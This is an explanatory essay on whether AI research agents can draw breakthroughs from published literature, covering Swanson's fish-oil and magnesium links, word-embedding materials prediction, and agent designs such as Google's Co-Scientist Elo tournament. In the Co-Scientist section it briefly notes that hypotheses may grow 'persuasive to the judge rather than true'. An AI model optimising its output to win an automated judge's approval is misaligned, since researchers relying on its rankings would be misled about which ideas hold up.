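# Whether AI research agents could draw breakthroughs from existing literature, and how such breakthroughs would be verified

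## What does it mean to find a breakthrough in existing literature?

A latent breakthrough is an important result that nobody has yet stated but that somebody could reach from published papers and stored data, without taking new measurements. Some researchers and writers argue that most scientific fields contain such results, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could now find them quickly. The usual reason, given by Kohli (2026) in the journal *Daedalus*, is that almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, for example, while an AI system can draw on both at once.

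*Do It Like Darwin*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2026, presents a bolder version of this claim. It notes that billions of dollars are going toward the idea of automating experiments, thousands at a time. It proposes a cheaper approach alongside this, in which today's AI systems could do "an enormous amount of valuable scientific work" using existing data, without a laboratory.

AI research agents are built on a language model, a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including scientific papers, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. They then train it further on tasks such as answering questions and solving problems. The model produces an answer one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from everything before it. It doesn't store the papers themselves, only what training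 left in those numbers, so it can reproduce a great deal of what scientists know but can also produce a plausible finding that no paper contains.

An AI agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as search and code, that plans and carries out many steps by itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots that only answer a query. An agent can break a goal into parts, run several processes at once, consult databases, and catch some of its own errors. The tools matter here because a model alone has only what it learned in training, whereas an agent can open a paper, download the dataset and run the statistics.

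### Patel's question

The puzzle became prominent in August 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Patel asked why models with "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and that this might point to a cure.

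Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and attributed this mostly to the models' lack of skill. In Amodei's view, the models had enough knowledge, particularly for biology, where a researcher has to know a lot, but were not yet good enough at combining it. Asked why their advantage in knowledge had not already led to such discoveries, Amodei said, "I don't really have an answer to that."

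The economist Alex Tabarrok took up the question in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He had quipped in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he found this "less clear", and he relayed Dwarkesh Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

The quip is partly right. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern points out that a language model does the task in its prompt and then stops, while human researchers keep thinking when they are not working and occasionally connect two distant facts. Nobody runs a model that way, and Gwern suspects that cost is a large part of the reason. Almost all combinations of facts are useless, so somebody would have to pay to generate a vast number of them and to run a second model that discards the useless ones.

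That position changed after early 2025. By June 2026, an AI had refuted a well-known conjecture in geometry. In *Grant Sanderson*, a conversation that month with the mathematics educator, Patel counted this as exactly the kind of connection the 2023 question had asked for, and admitted to "totally moving the goalpost". In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AIs do "search-and-match discovery" across mathematics on a large scale, and expected them to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

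When Patel first asked the question in 2023, however, the example was a medical cure. A series of correct proofs shows that models can combine known ideas into something new, which Amodei could not show then, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a drug.

### Four claims, not one

"AI agents could quickly find breakthroughs in the existing literature" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four:

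1. Latent breakthroughs exist in most fields.
2. AI agents can find them.
3. Agents can find them fast.
4. People can tell the real ones from the rest.

The proposal needs all four claims to be true, and any one could be false even if the others are true. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent.

*Do It Like Darwin* argues from a single case that breakthroughs can be found in existing literature. The geologist Charles Lyell had already argued that slow natural processes shaped the Earth over immense periods. Breeders had shown how much selection can change a species. Chihuahuas and mastiffs, for example, descend from the same extinct wolves. Darwin applied both ideas to nature, drew on Malthus, and had the theory of natural selection by 1838. According to the essay, he needed no new experiments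 to reach it.

Readers objected in the comments that Darwin is a bad example because he gathered a great deal of new evidence on the voyage of HMS *Beagle* and also did geological fieldwork. The essay's author conceded the point about fieldwork but replied that somebody *could* have reached the theory without the voyage. That may be true. A second objection, that the example relies on hindsight, is harder to answer. Many theories fit a limited body of data, and a reader in 1830 who didn't know the answer might have found that a wrong theory fitted just as well.

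The essay's stated target is the view that progress without new experiments is *impossible*, and one good counterexample would be enough to refute that. The claim about "most fields" is much larger and would need something like a survey, which doesn't exist. In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview, Patel asked the mathematician how much the world would gain if somebody applied every known technique to every open problem. Tao replied that "we don't have the data to fully answer it yet", and he was talking about mathematics, which at least has lists of open problems.

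Even if the literature does contain breakthroughs, agents may look for them in the wrong places. Tang and Yang (2026) had five agent frameworks, running on five language models, generate 219,655 research ideas in different fields. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same area, and they stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. This is discouraging if the valuable links are between distant fields. The ideas also matched later human research less well, but that result is harder to interpret, because an idea that no human pursued may be either a poor one or a breakthrough that researchers missed.

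How quickly an agent can find a breakthrough depends on whether we time the proposal or its confirmation. The clearest acceleration so far is in software security. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes a dramatic rise from 2025 to 2026 in the rate at which people report vulnerabilities in projects such as cURL, OpenSSL and Firefox. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had agents collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain. A flaw in public code resembles a latent result in the literature because both are in plain view before anyone notices them. But a programmer can often confirm a flaw by running the program, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. For much of science, as Google DeepMind puts it, "the lab sets the pace", so a cure that an agent proposes in an afternoon would take longer to confirm.

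The remaining problem is telling real breakthroughs from false ones. Tao argues that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate, which moves the bottleneck to evaluating them. Scientists can argue over one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they cannot do this for a thousand papers a day. If agents quickly listed all hundred latent breakthroughs in a field, but the list also contained a hundred thousand plausible falsehoods, nobody would be better off.

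### Five things a search can yield

The phrase "existing literature" is also broad. A search can turn up at least five kinds of things, which leave very different amounts of work to do.

The kind of breakthrough Patel had in mind is a link between two separate literatures. For example, some papers might report that a substance lowers a certain quantity in the blood, while others report that the same quantity is high in a certain disease, and nobody has read both. Literature-based discovery is the search for new hypotheses of this kind. Its founder, Don Swanson, called what it looks for "undiscovered public knowledge", a phrase that Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* applies to neglected papers in general. Sanderson told Patel about a link that was found by chance in conversation. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta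 function, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A link within mathematics needs a proof, while a medical link always needs an experiment, because the inference can be wrong even when both sets of papers are right. For instance, lowering the quantity won't cure the disease if the high reading is a consequence of the disease rather than a cause.

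A new analysis of existing data can also produce a discovery. Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from observations that Tycho Brahe had spent decades making. Whether such a result needs new measurements to confirm it depends on how much data there is. With a large dataset, an analyst can hold part of the data back and test the pattern on it. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, rested on about six data points, and Tao told Patel that Kepler was lucky. Johann Bode later fitted a different rule to the planets' distances, and Uranus and Ceres, which is in the asteroid belt, were found where it predicted. But Neptune was found far from where the rule predicted, and the rule turned out to be a fluke. Even a pattern that passes every check of this kind may not reveal its cause, and in biology finding the cause usually requires lab experiments.

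A forgotten result doesn't quite fit the definition of a latent breakthrough, since somebody has already stated it, but it belongs here because it can have the same effect on a field. Leith (2026), in *How AI is unlocking the mysteries of history*, writes with excitement about proofs buried in the "squiggles" of historic figures. Tao mentions a more modest case, in which people tried AI models on the Erdős problems, a collection of more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the models sometimes found that a problem already had a published solution. Elicit lists some ordinary reasons why papers are overlooked, including poor indexing, publication in a foreign language, and being ahead of their time. Other papers are obscure because they are bad, so a forgotten result still has to be checked. Careful reading is enough to check a proof, but an experiment may have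 to be repeated.

A breakthrough can also come from applying a method from one field to a problem in another. *Do It Like Darwin* describes a system that was given the task of predicting how cells respond to a disturbance, such as a drug or a genetic change. It searched other fields for problems with the same structure and found one in economics. Consumers differ in how they react to a policy, and an average hides those differences, so economists treat the population as a mixture of several hidden groups. Applied to cells and combined with an existing method, this technique cut one measure of prediction error from 1.65 to 0.13. Checking that improvement doesn't require a new experiment, because the test uses measurements that biologists have already made. A claim about what a particular untested drug does to a cell would still require one.

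Finally, there are theorems that mathematicians could prove with the tools they already have. Almost all of the fifty or so Erdős problems that AI had helped to solve by the time of Tao's interview had next to no literature, and the typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Verifying these proofs requires no experiment. Somebody has to check the proof, unless it is a formal proof, which is written so that a computer program can check every step.

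Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the same divide in terms of cost. In mathematics and program search, a system can check its own proposed ideas at almost no cost, often as soon as it proposes them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and still settles only part of the question.

### True, new and important

A discovery has to be true, new and important, so verifying one fully means showing all three. A candidate can easily meet two of these conditions and fail the third. Bode's rule was new and would have been important, but it was false. A solution to an Erdős problem that turns up in an old journal is true but not new. The correct product of two random forty-digit numbers is true and almost certainly new, but it is unimportant.

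They also need different evidence. Experiments and proof checks help test whether a claim is true. To establish novelty, somebody has to search what others have written and, ideally, what they know but have not published, which is much harder to search. A dispute from September 2026 shows how separate these checks are. Anthropic announced that 950 of its agents, working for 21 hours, had flagged a repeating pattern in DNA around a known enzyme, and said that nobody had catalogued it before. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, records two complaints. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the Copenhagen team had already found the pattern. Another biologist said that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Dated laboratory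 records could settle the first complaint but not the second.

Importance takes the longest to settle. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that top scientists credited its new models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas", and warns that experts may struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Experts have not always agreed on human discoveries either. Évariste Galois submitted the work that led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, but it was rejected. Sanderson calls the papers incoherent and the proof incomplete, so the rejection was partly justified. Mathematicians took most of a century to agree that the idea was good, and its uses in physics and cryptography came later.

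## Do most fields hold undiscovered ideas in what is already published?

The best-known argument that most fields hold undiscovered ideas comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he argued that researchers miss connections because of how they divide up their work. Nobody can read all of science, so each researcher joins a specialty whose papers one person can follow, and when a specialty grows too large, it splits. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), Swanson and Smalheiser reviewed ten years of work on this idea and pointed out that the number of specialties rises as the literature grows, while each stays about the same size.

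The number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. With 100 specialties there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Swanson and Smalheiser suspected that the "information explosion" was really an explosion of unnoticed connections.

This argument applies to medicine and to any other field that has split into specialties, so it is the best general reason to expect undiscovered breakthroughs in published work. But it shows only that researchers could easily overlook a link between two literatures, not that such a link exists or would matter. Swanson responded by looking for such links, and he found some.

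### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers go into spasm. Swanson worked through the titles of medical papers on the syndrome and on fish oil. His reasoning, as *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* retells it, had three steps:

1. Patients with Raynaud's syndrome (C) tend to have thick blood, and their platelets clump together easily (B).
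2. Fish oil (A) contains a fatty acid called EPA, which makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump (B).
3. So fish oil (A) might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome (C).

Swanson looked for literatures on A and C that were complementary and noninteractive. A reader who combines complementary literatures learns something that neither contains alone. Noninteractive literatures do not cite each other, and other papers seldom or never cite them together, as was the case with those on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

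Citations are a rough test of whether anybody has noticed a link. A doctor may have thought of it and never written it down, and Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledge that they looked only for printed evidence. A chain of this kind draws attention to something that may be worth investigating, but they are clear that it does not prove that A affects C.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College soon investigated it. They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long their fingers withstood cold before the blood stopped flowing. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), gives the fish-oil group's median time as 31.3 minutes at the start and 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no other disease behind it, benefited. At a later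 visit, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

Swanson cited an early report of this trial to support his main point, that isolated literatures can be a source of new knowledge, but the trial is weak support. The rise from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes is a before-and-after change in the fish-oil patients, and the comparison with olive oil involves only a few people. The researchers report a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

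It also isn't clear that Swanson influenced the trial. Its abstract gives its own physiological reason for expecting a benefit, which is that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. The Albany team may well have had the idea independently, and a citation search cannot rule that out.

Later trials did not strengthen the case for fish oil. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covers 20 randomised trials, three of them on essential fatty acids, and reports no significant difference for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so fish oil might still help some patients, but nobody has shown that it does.

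### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson had more evidence for his 1988 paper on magnesium and migraine. He found eleven indirect connections, which together suggested that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. One involved "spreading depression", a wave of suppressed activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Some papers reported that magnesium can inhibit these waves, and others that the waves may play a part in migraine attacks. Another connection involved epilepsy. Researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and other papers associated epilepsy with migraine.

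By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than twelve research groups had reported low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took it. One of the early trials, *Magnesium prophylaxis of menstrual migraine* (1991), had only 20 patients. Pain fell in both the magnesium and placebo groups, but it fell further with magnesium.

Two larger trials, published four months apart in the same journal, had conflicting results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients took 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the last four weeks, attack frequency had fallen by 41.6 percent on magnesium and 15.8 percent on placebo. In *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996), the researchers planned to enrol 150 patients and checked the results after 69. They counted treatment as a success if a patient's attacks became at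 least 50 percent shorter or milder. It succeeded for 10 of the 35 patients on magnesium and 10 of the 34 on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial.

The two teams used different magnesium compounds and different main measures, but that doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the team that stopped early saw no benefit in the number of attacks either. However, *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* (2016) combines ten trials of oral magnesium with 789 participants and reports that it made attacks both less frequent and less intense. The effects were large, with odds ratios of 0.20 and 0.27, where 1 would mean no difference, but some of the trials did not randomise their patients properly, which tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit.

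*Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) lists eight reviews of the evidence. Three found no clear benefit, and one of the favourable reviews rated oral magnesium only "possibly effective". The question is still open enough that in November 2025 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, issued a plan for a new review, *Magnesium supplementation for migraine prophylaxis* (2025).

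One of Swanson's eleven connections, through spreading depression, may explain part of the disagreement. Researchers associate spreading depression with aura, the visual and other disturbances that about a third of migraine patients experience. If magnesium works by damping spreading depression, it should help those patients most. In a trial of 60 patients described by Dominguez and colleagues, intravenous magnesium relieved the headache within an hour in 50 percent of patients with aura, compared with 13.3 percent on placebo. Among patients without aura, the difference was not significant. The 1996 trial that stopped early had enrolled patients without aura, so it may have tested magnesium on the patients least likely to benefit. This is only a guess, because an infusion during an attack is a different treatment from a daily pill.

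Swanson claimed that the two links deserved investigation, and he was right, at least about magnesium. Magnesium probably helps some people with migraine, but fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome remains a hypothesis with one small, encouraging trial. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on discovery from text, therefore overstates the evidence when it describes trials as having validated both links.

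### Why so few discoveries followed

*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that personal experience helped Swanson choose which A and which C to examine. He had Raynaud's syndrome and often suffered from migraines. In 2006 he proposed that endurance athletes run a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and he was a lifelong runner who had that too. A program without such hints has to consider all the other combinations.

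The literature contains a great many A–B–C chains. Suppose that papers on fish oil mention 100 processes in the body, and that papers on each process mention 50 diseases. That makes 5,000 chains from fish oil alone, and a thousand such substances would make five million. If the number of substances, processes per substance and diseases per process each doubled as the literature grew, the number of chains would rise eightfold, to 40 million. Many chains connect the same substance to the same disease, so there are fewer hypotheses than chains, but still far more than anybody could check. If one chain in ten thousand led to a real discovery, the original five million would contain 500 discoveries, and a researcher who picked chains at random would expect to check ten thousand to find one.

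A chain doesn't even show whether A is good or bad for C. Other researchers already had evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser then found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug might make patients' confusion worse. Both connections could be real, and only a study of patients could show which one matters more.

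Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to narrow the search. The user picks a disease and a substance, and the program collects the titles of papers on each from MEDLINE, a medical database that held about 8 million records in 1996. It lists every word that occurs in both sets of titles, except about 5,000 excluded words, and shows the matching titles together. The user still has to recognise which matches are meaningful. The program can also suggest substances for a given disease, but the user still chooses among them. Today's AI agents have better ways of ranking candidates, but they start from the same very large number of combinations.

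A deeper difficulty with ranking is that the hypotheses most likely to be true are often the least interesting, as Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and two other practitioners of literature-based discovery observe in an essay published by the OECD. If the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too, but any specialist would think of that. The further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more it would surprise a specialist and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. A program that favours safe links therefore produces obvious ones, and changing it to favour surprising links makes it produce mostly false ones.

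Literature-based discovery has produced few specific hypotheses for the size of the field. Swanson and Smalheiser counted seven examples in their first ten years, and they acknowledged that in two of these the paired literatures were already in contact. Smalheiser and colleagues counted roughly 25 specific published hypotheses across several research groups, some of which experiments have confirmed. By late 2021 the field had produced more than 1,900 publications, most of them about methods.

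Part of the explanation is how researchers measured progress. For more than three decades, according to Elicit, they mostly tested new programs by checking whether they could rediscover the fish-oil and magnesium links and a few others. A program can do well on that test without finding anything new, and a designer who knows the answers can tune the program until it does well. The alternative was to test whether a program could predict which terms would start to appear together in later papers. But many such pairs, like "diabetes" and "blood sugar", are trivial, so a high score might mean very little.

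The other part is that few working scientists used the programs. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about one of them, notes that Swanson's ideas were popular with information scientists but had seen little uptake among biomedical researchers. Smalheiser and colleagues blame this partly on the software, which was often slow and did not explain its suggestions, and partly on its developers presenting their work at conferences that laboratory scientists don't attend. If hardly anybody tested the candidates, a short list of confirmed discoveries is weak evidence that the literature contains few discoveries.

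An idea found in the literature can reach patients quickly when people want an answer, as one case from the pandemic shows. In late January 2020, the company BenevolentAI searched a database of relationships drawn from the literature for existing drugs that might both hinder the new coronavirus and calm inflammation. According to Elicit, BenevolentAI's researchers cut 378 candidates to six within two days and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In a clinical trial, patients who took it recovered faster and fewer of them died, and US regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. Unlike most candidates, baricitinib already had a known safety record, and there were enough patients and money for a trial.

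### Predicting materials from abstracts

The best-known attempt outside medicine dates from 2019, when Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory looked for new thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity. They ran an algorithm called Word2Vec on 3.3 million materials science abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. The algorithm gave each of about 500,000 words, including chemical formulas, a list of 200 numbers called a word embedding, and adjusted the numbers until words that occurred in similar contexts had similar lists.

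The numbers came to reflect some chemistry, although nobody had given the algorithm any. For example, subtracting the numbers for a ferromagnetic alloy from those for "ferromagnetic" and adding those for an antiferromagnetic alloy gives a result close to "antiferromagnetic". The team then ranked materials by how similar their numbers were to those for "thermoelectric". A material could rank high even if no abstract had mentioned it as a thermoelectric, because researchers had described it in the same terms as known thermoelectrics. This is a form of Swanson's model, with the shared vocabulary as B.

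To test the ranking, the team repeated the procedure for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published up to then. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* reports that a top-50 material was, on average, eight times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years, and three times as likely as a random material with a suitable electronic structure. Over the following decade, measurements showed that three of the top five candidates from 2009 had thermoelectric properties.

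The threefold figure is fairer, since no materials scientist would choose from the whole list at random. But it measures what scientists went on to *study*, and a ranking could score well by detecting where the field was already heading. The three materials from 2009 are better evidence because scientists measured them and they worked. They suggest that the abstracts contained usable hints years in advance, but there are only three, and scientists found them without the ranking. As of October 2025, Elicit still described a lack of new materials discovered by following up predictions from the current literature.

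### Darwin, Einstein and whole theories

Each of these cases involves a single link, such as one between a drug and a disease. *Do It Like Darwin* makes the larger claim that an entire theory can lie in published work. Swanson and Smalheiser had allowed for something similar, since they thought an analogy could also connect isolated literatures. Darwin drew such analogies from geology and breeding. According to the essay, he thought about a species of tree much as Lyell thought about a mountain, and he replaced the breeder with the environment.

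The details of Darwin's work strengthen the objection that he gathered new data. His evidence included variation among Galápagos finches and the distribution of species found only in certain places, much of which was previously unknown to science. He also drew on his own fieldwork as a geologist when he joined geology to biology, whereas an agent would only have read about both.

As for hindsight, the essay's own example of dogs would also have fitted a wrong theory. The range of breeds suggests that selection can do almost anything, but they were all still dogs, so a reader at the time could just as reasonably have concluded that selection changes a species but never creates a new one. The published facts allowed either theory, and observations like those from the *Beagle* helped to decide between them. Even if an agent could have stated natural selection from the literature of the time,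 it would have had little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

One commenter thought Einstein would have made a better example than Darwin. The essay's author disagreed, saying that Einstein relied on thought experiments rather than on data from another field. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had already used Einstein to argue for the opposite conclusion in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He is one of the sceptics the essay sets out to answer.

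Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is applying a known rule to a case, as in a mathematical proof. Induction is inferring a rule from many cases. Abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising, sometimes from a single instance. Zahavy grants that large language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces a new scientific theory.

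His evidence is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and so nothing to prompt it to rethink space and time.

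Zahavy thinks an AI could have noticed that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's idea of absolute time and, given Einstein's starting assumptions, could plausibly have derived the equations. It might even have avoided the mistake that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they found the right mathematical object but discarded it because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's theory in simple cases.

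Zahavy thinks a language model could not have come up with the assumptions. The central one is that a person in a sealed, accelerating box cannot tell acceleration from gravity. Einstein reached it by imagining how it would feel to fall, which a language model has never experienced. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a "world model", a simulated environment in which they can act and observe the consequences. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences.

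The point about errors is a good one against any system that only fits data. The rest of the argument is weaker because it depends on one discovery and on Einstein's own account of how he made it. Einstein's use of physical imagination doesn't show that nobody could have reached the same idea another way, for instance by asking why gravity makes all bodies fall at the same rate. Physicists had published that fact long before and had confirmed it to about one part in a billion, so an AI that looks for unexplained coincidences in the literature might have noticed it.

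Zahavy's example supports the view that the literature contains breakthroughs. Einstein formulated general relativity without new measurements, and its most famous confirmation, the bending of starlight, came years afterwards. By the definition used here, it was a latent breakthrough in 1907. Zahavy doubts whether a language model could have found it. That doubt doesn't apply to most of the connections Swanson studied, because linking magnesium to migraine, for example, requires no new concepts, only two sets of papers that already share a vocabulary.

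### From a few cases to most fields

Nobody appears to have estimated how many latent results any field contains, let alone compared fields. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* says that its title question may have no answer. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a program called Mine the Gap!, which lists pairs of topics that researchers in a field often study separately but have never discussed in the same article. Counting these pairs in every field would be easy and would be the nearest thing to a count of latent results, but most of the pairs presumably have never been discussed together because the topics are unrelated.

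Better evidence would come from a survey that chose fields at random, searched each with the same effort, and followed up every candidate, including those that failed. If most of the sampled fields yielded at least one important result, the claim that most fields hold undiscovered ideas would have real support. If only medicine and materials science did, the claim would be false, at least for that method of searching.

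Two independent searches of the same field could also give a rough estimate of how many latent results it holds, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose one team confirms 20 latent results, another confirms 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the latent results in the field, its 30 results imply a total of about 100. Both teams would probably find the easy results first, so the true number would be higher. The hard part is confirming the results, which takes years in most fields.

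The successes in biomedicine can't replace such a survey, because people mostly looked there. By the end of the 2010s, nearly all methods of literature-based discovery, and the examples used to validate them, came from the life sciences. People who searched and found nothing mostly had no reason to publish, so nobody knows how many attempts failed.

Biomedicine is also unusually well suited to the method. OpenAlex, a database of research papers, assigns more than 37 million of them to medicine, the most of any subject, so researchers can easily miss relevant work in other specialties. Biologists often have to start with correlations, such as a gene that is common among people with a disease, and these programs find chains of correlations. Biologists also have large public databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. A field with fewer papers, or one whose researchers all follow the same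 few experiments, might have far fewer links left to find.

Swanson's argument about specialties gives a reason to expect unnoticed links in other fields too, such as chemistry, economics or linguistics, and the thermoelectric materials are weak evidence that it holds outside medicine. But finding a link is not in itself a breakthrough. Of the cases that began with a search of the literature, only baricitinib clearly led to a new treatment within a year, and that search was for a new use for existing drugs.

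## How do AI agents search papers and data for new ideas?

Swanson and Smalheiser's program listed possible links and left the user to pick out the meaningful ones. An AI agent writes a complete hypothesis and explains the reasoning behind it. It can produce hundreds of these for a single question, more than most scientists would read, so it also needs a way to choose which to keep. Four methods are common, and they differ in where the agent looks for ideas and what criteria it uses to select them.

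### Generating ideas from retrieved papers

The most widespread method needs only a research question and a search engine for papers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of these systems, trace it to a program called SciMON. It has four steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The agent searches for papers related to the question and collects their findings.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads the findings and writes an idea.
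3. **Compare.** The agent looks for the published work closest to the idea and scores how much the two differ.
4. **Revise.** If they are too similar, the model rewrites the idea and the agent compares it again.

Later systems vary the first two steps. Chain-of-Ideas, for example, arranges the papers in the order the field developed, so that the model can propose what might come next.

The comparison is the hardest step to do well. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) describes one version. For each idea, a model writes three search queries, and an academic search engine returns up to 15 papers for each query. A program then turns every paper into a list of numbers, much as Word2Vec did with single words in the thermoelectric study. The model rewrites the idea as a title and abstract so that the program can process it in the same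 way. A language model then judges whether the idea is new, using the ten papers whose numbers are most similar to the idea's.

Shen and colleagues tested this judge on 98 ideas that experts in language processing had already rated. Its verdicts matched the experts' average verdict 63 percent of the time, while two experts agreed only 57 percent of the time. The judge is therefore roughly as good as an expert, though neither is much better than chance.

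Other things being equal, ideas further from current knowledge are less likely to be true, and even a perfect judge of novelty would not solve this problem. Ding and colleagues describe two experiments by Si and colleagues that illustrate it. In the first, experts rated an AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the second, people carried out both the AI's and the humans' ideas, and the ones that had seemed highly novel did not hold up.

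### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist makes its hypotheses compete. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe a team of agents that all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0. A scientist types in a research goal and can add papers, preferences and practical limits, such as which experiments the laboratory can do. The agents then work through five steps:

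1. **Generate.** One agent searches the web for papers and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
2. **Review.** A second agent discards hypotheses with obvious flaws and checks the rest against the literature. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and examine each one separately.
3. **Debate.** A third agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner. Those near the top of the ranking get a debate of several rounds, and the others a single comparison.
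4. **Rank.** Each result changes the ratings of both hypotheses.
5. **Refine.** Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The originals stay in the tournament, so a new version still has to earn its place.

Another agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions. The cycle then repeats, and at the end the scientist receives an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses.

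The ratings use the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match, the system calculates an expected score for each side, which is roughly its chance of winning:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the match, it updates both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far one match can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice in chess.

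Suppose K is 32 and a new hypothesis rated 1200 is compared with one rated 1400. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, rising to 1224, and the other hypothesis falls to 1376. If it loses, as expected, it drops only about 8 points, to 1192, and the other rises to 1408. An upset changes the ratings more because it is stronger evidence that they were wrong.

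A language model decides which hypothesis wins each match in the tournament, whereas in chess the rules decide. A lead of 200 points means that the model would probably prefer the higher-rated hypothesis about three times out of four, not that either hypothesis is true. The winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, and every new hypothesis starts at 1200, so the average rating stays at 1200 and one hypothesis finishes on top even if all of them are false.

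Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the ratings were related to correctness. They gave the system difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. This is evidence that the debates can filter out errors, but these questions have established answers. A model may identify a right answer because it fits what scientists already know, while a new hypothesis goes beyond existing knowledge.

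Averaged across 203 research goals, the ratings also rose as the system worked. This is harder to interpret, because the agents revise their hypotheses in response to the same kind of criticism that decides the matches. The hypotheses may have improved, or they may only have become better at winning matches. Ding and colleagues warn that a tournament of this kind can settle on ideas that are "persuasive to the judge rather than true".

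Human experts ranked the system's output against that of three other AI models on 11 research goals. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but only slightly better than the overall average of 2.5. Laboratory tests of a few of its proposals are better evidence than any of these rankings.

### Borrowing solutions from other fields

In the third method, an agent looks for a field where researchers have already solved a problem with the same structure. Shen and colleagues at Stanford University took their definition of an analogy from cognitive science. Two problems are analogous if their parts are related in the same way, even if the parts themselves have nothing in common.

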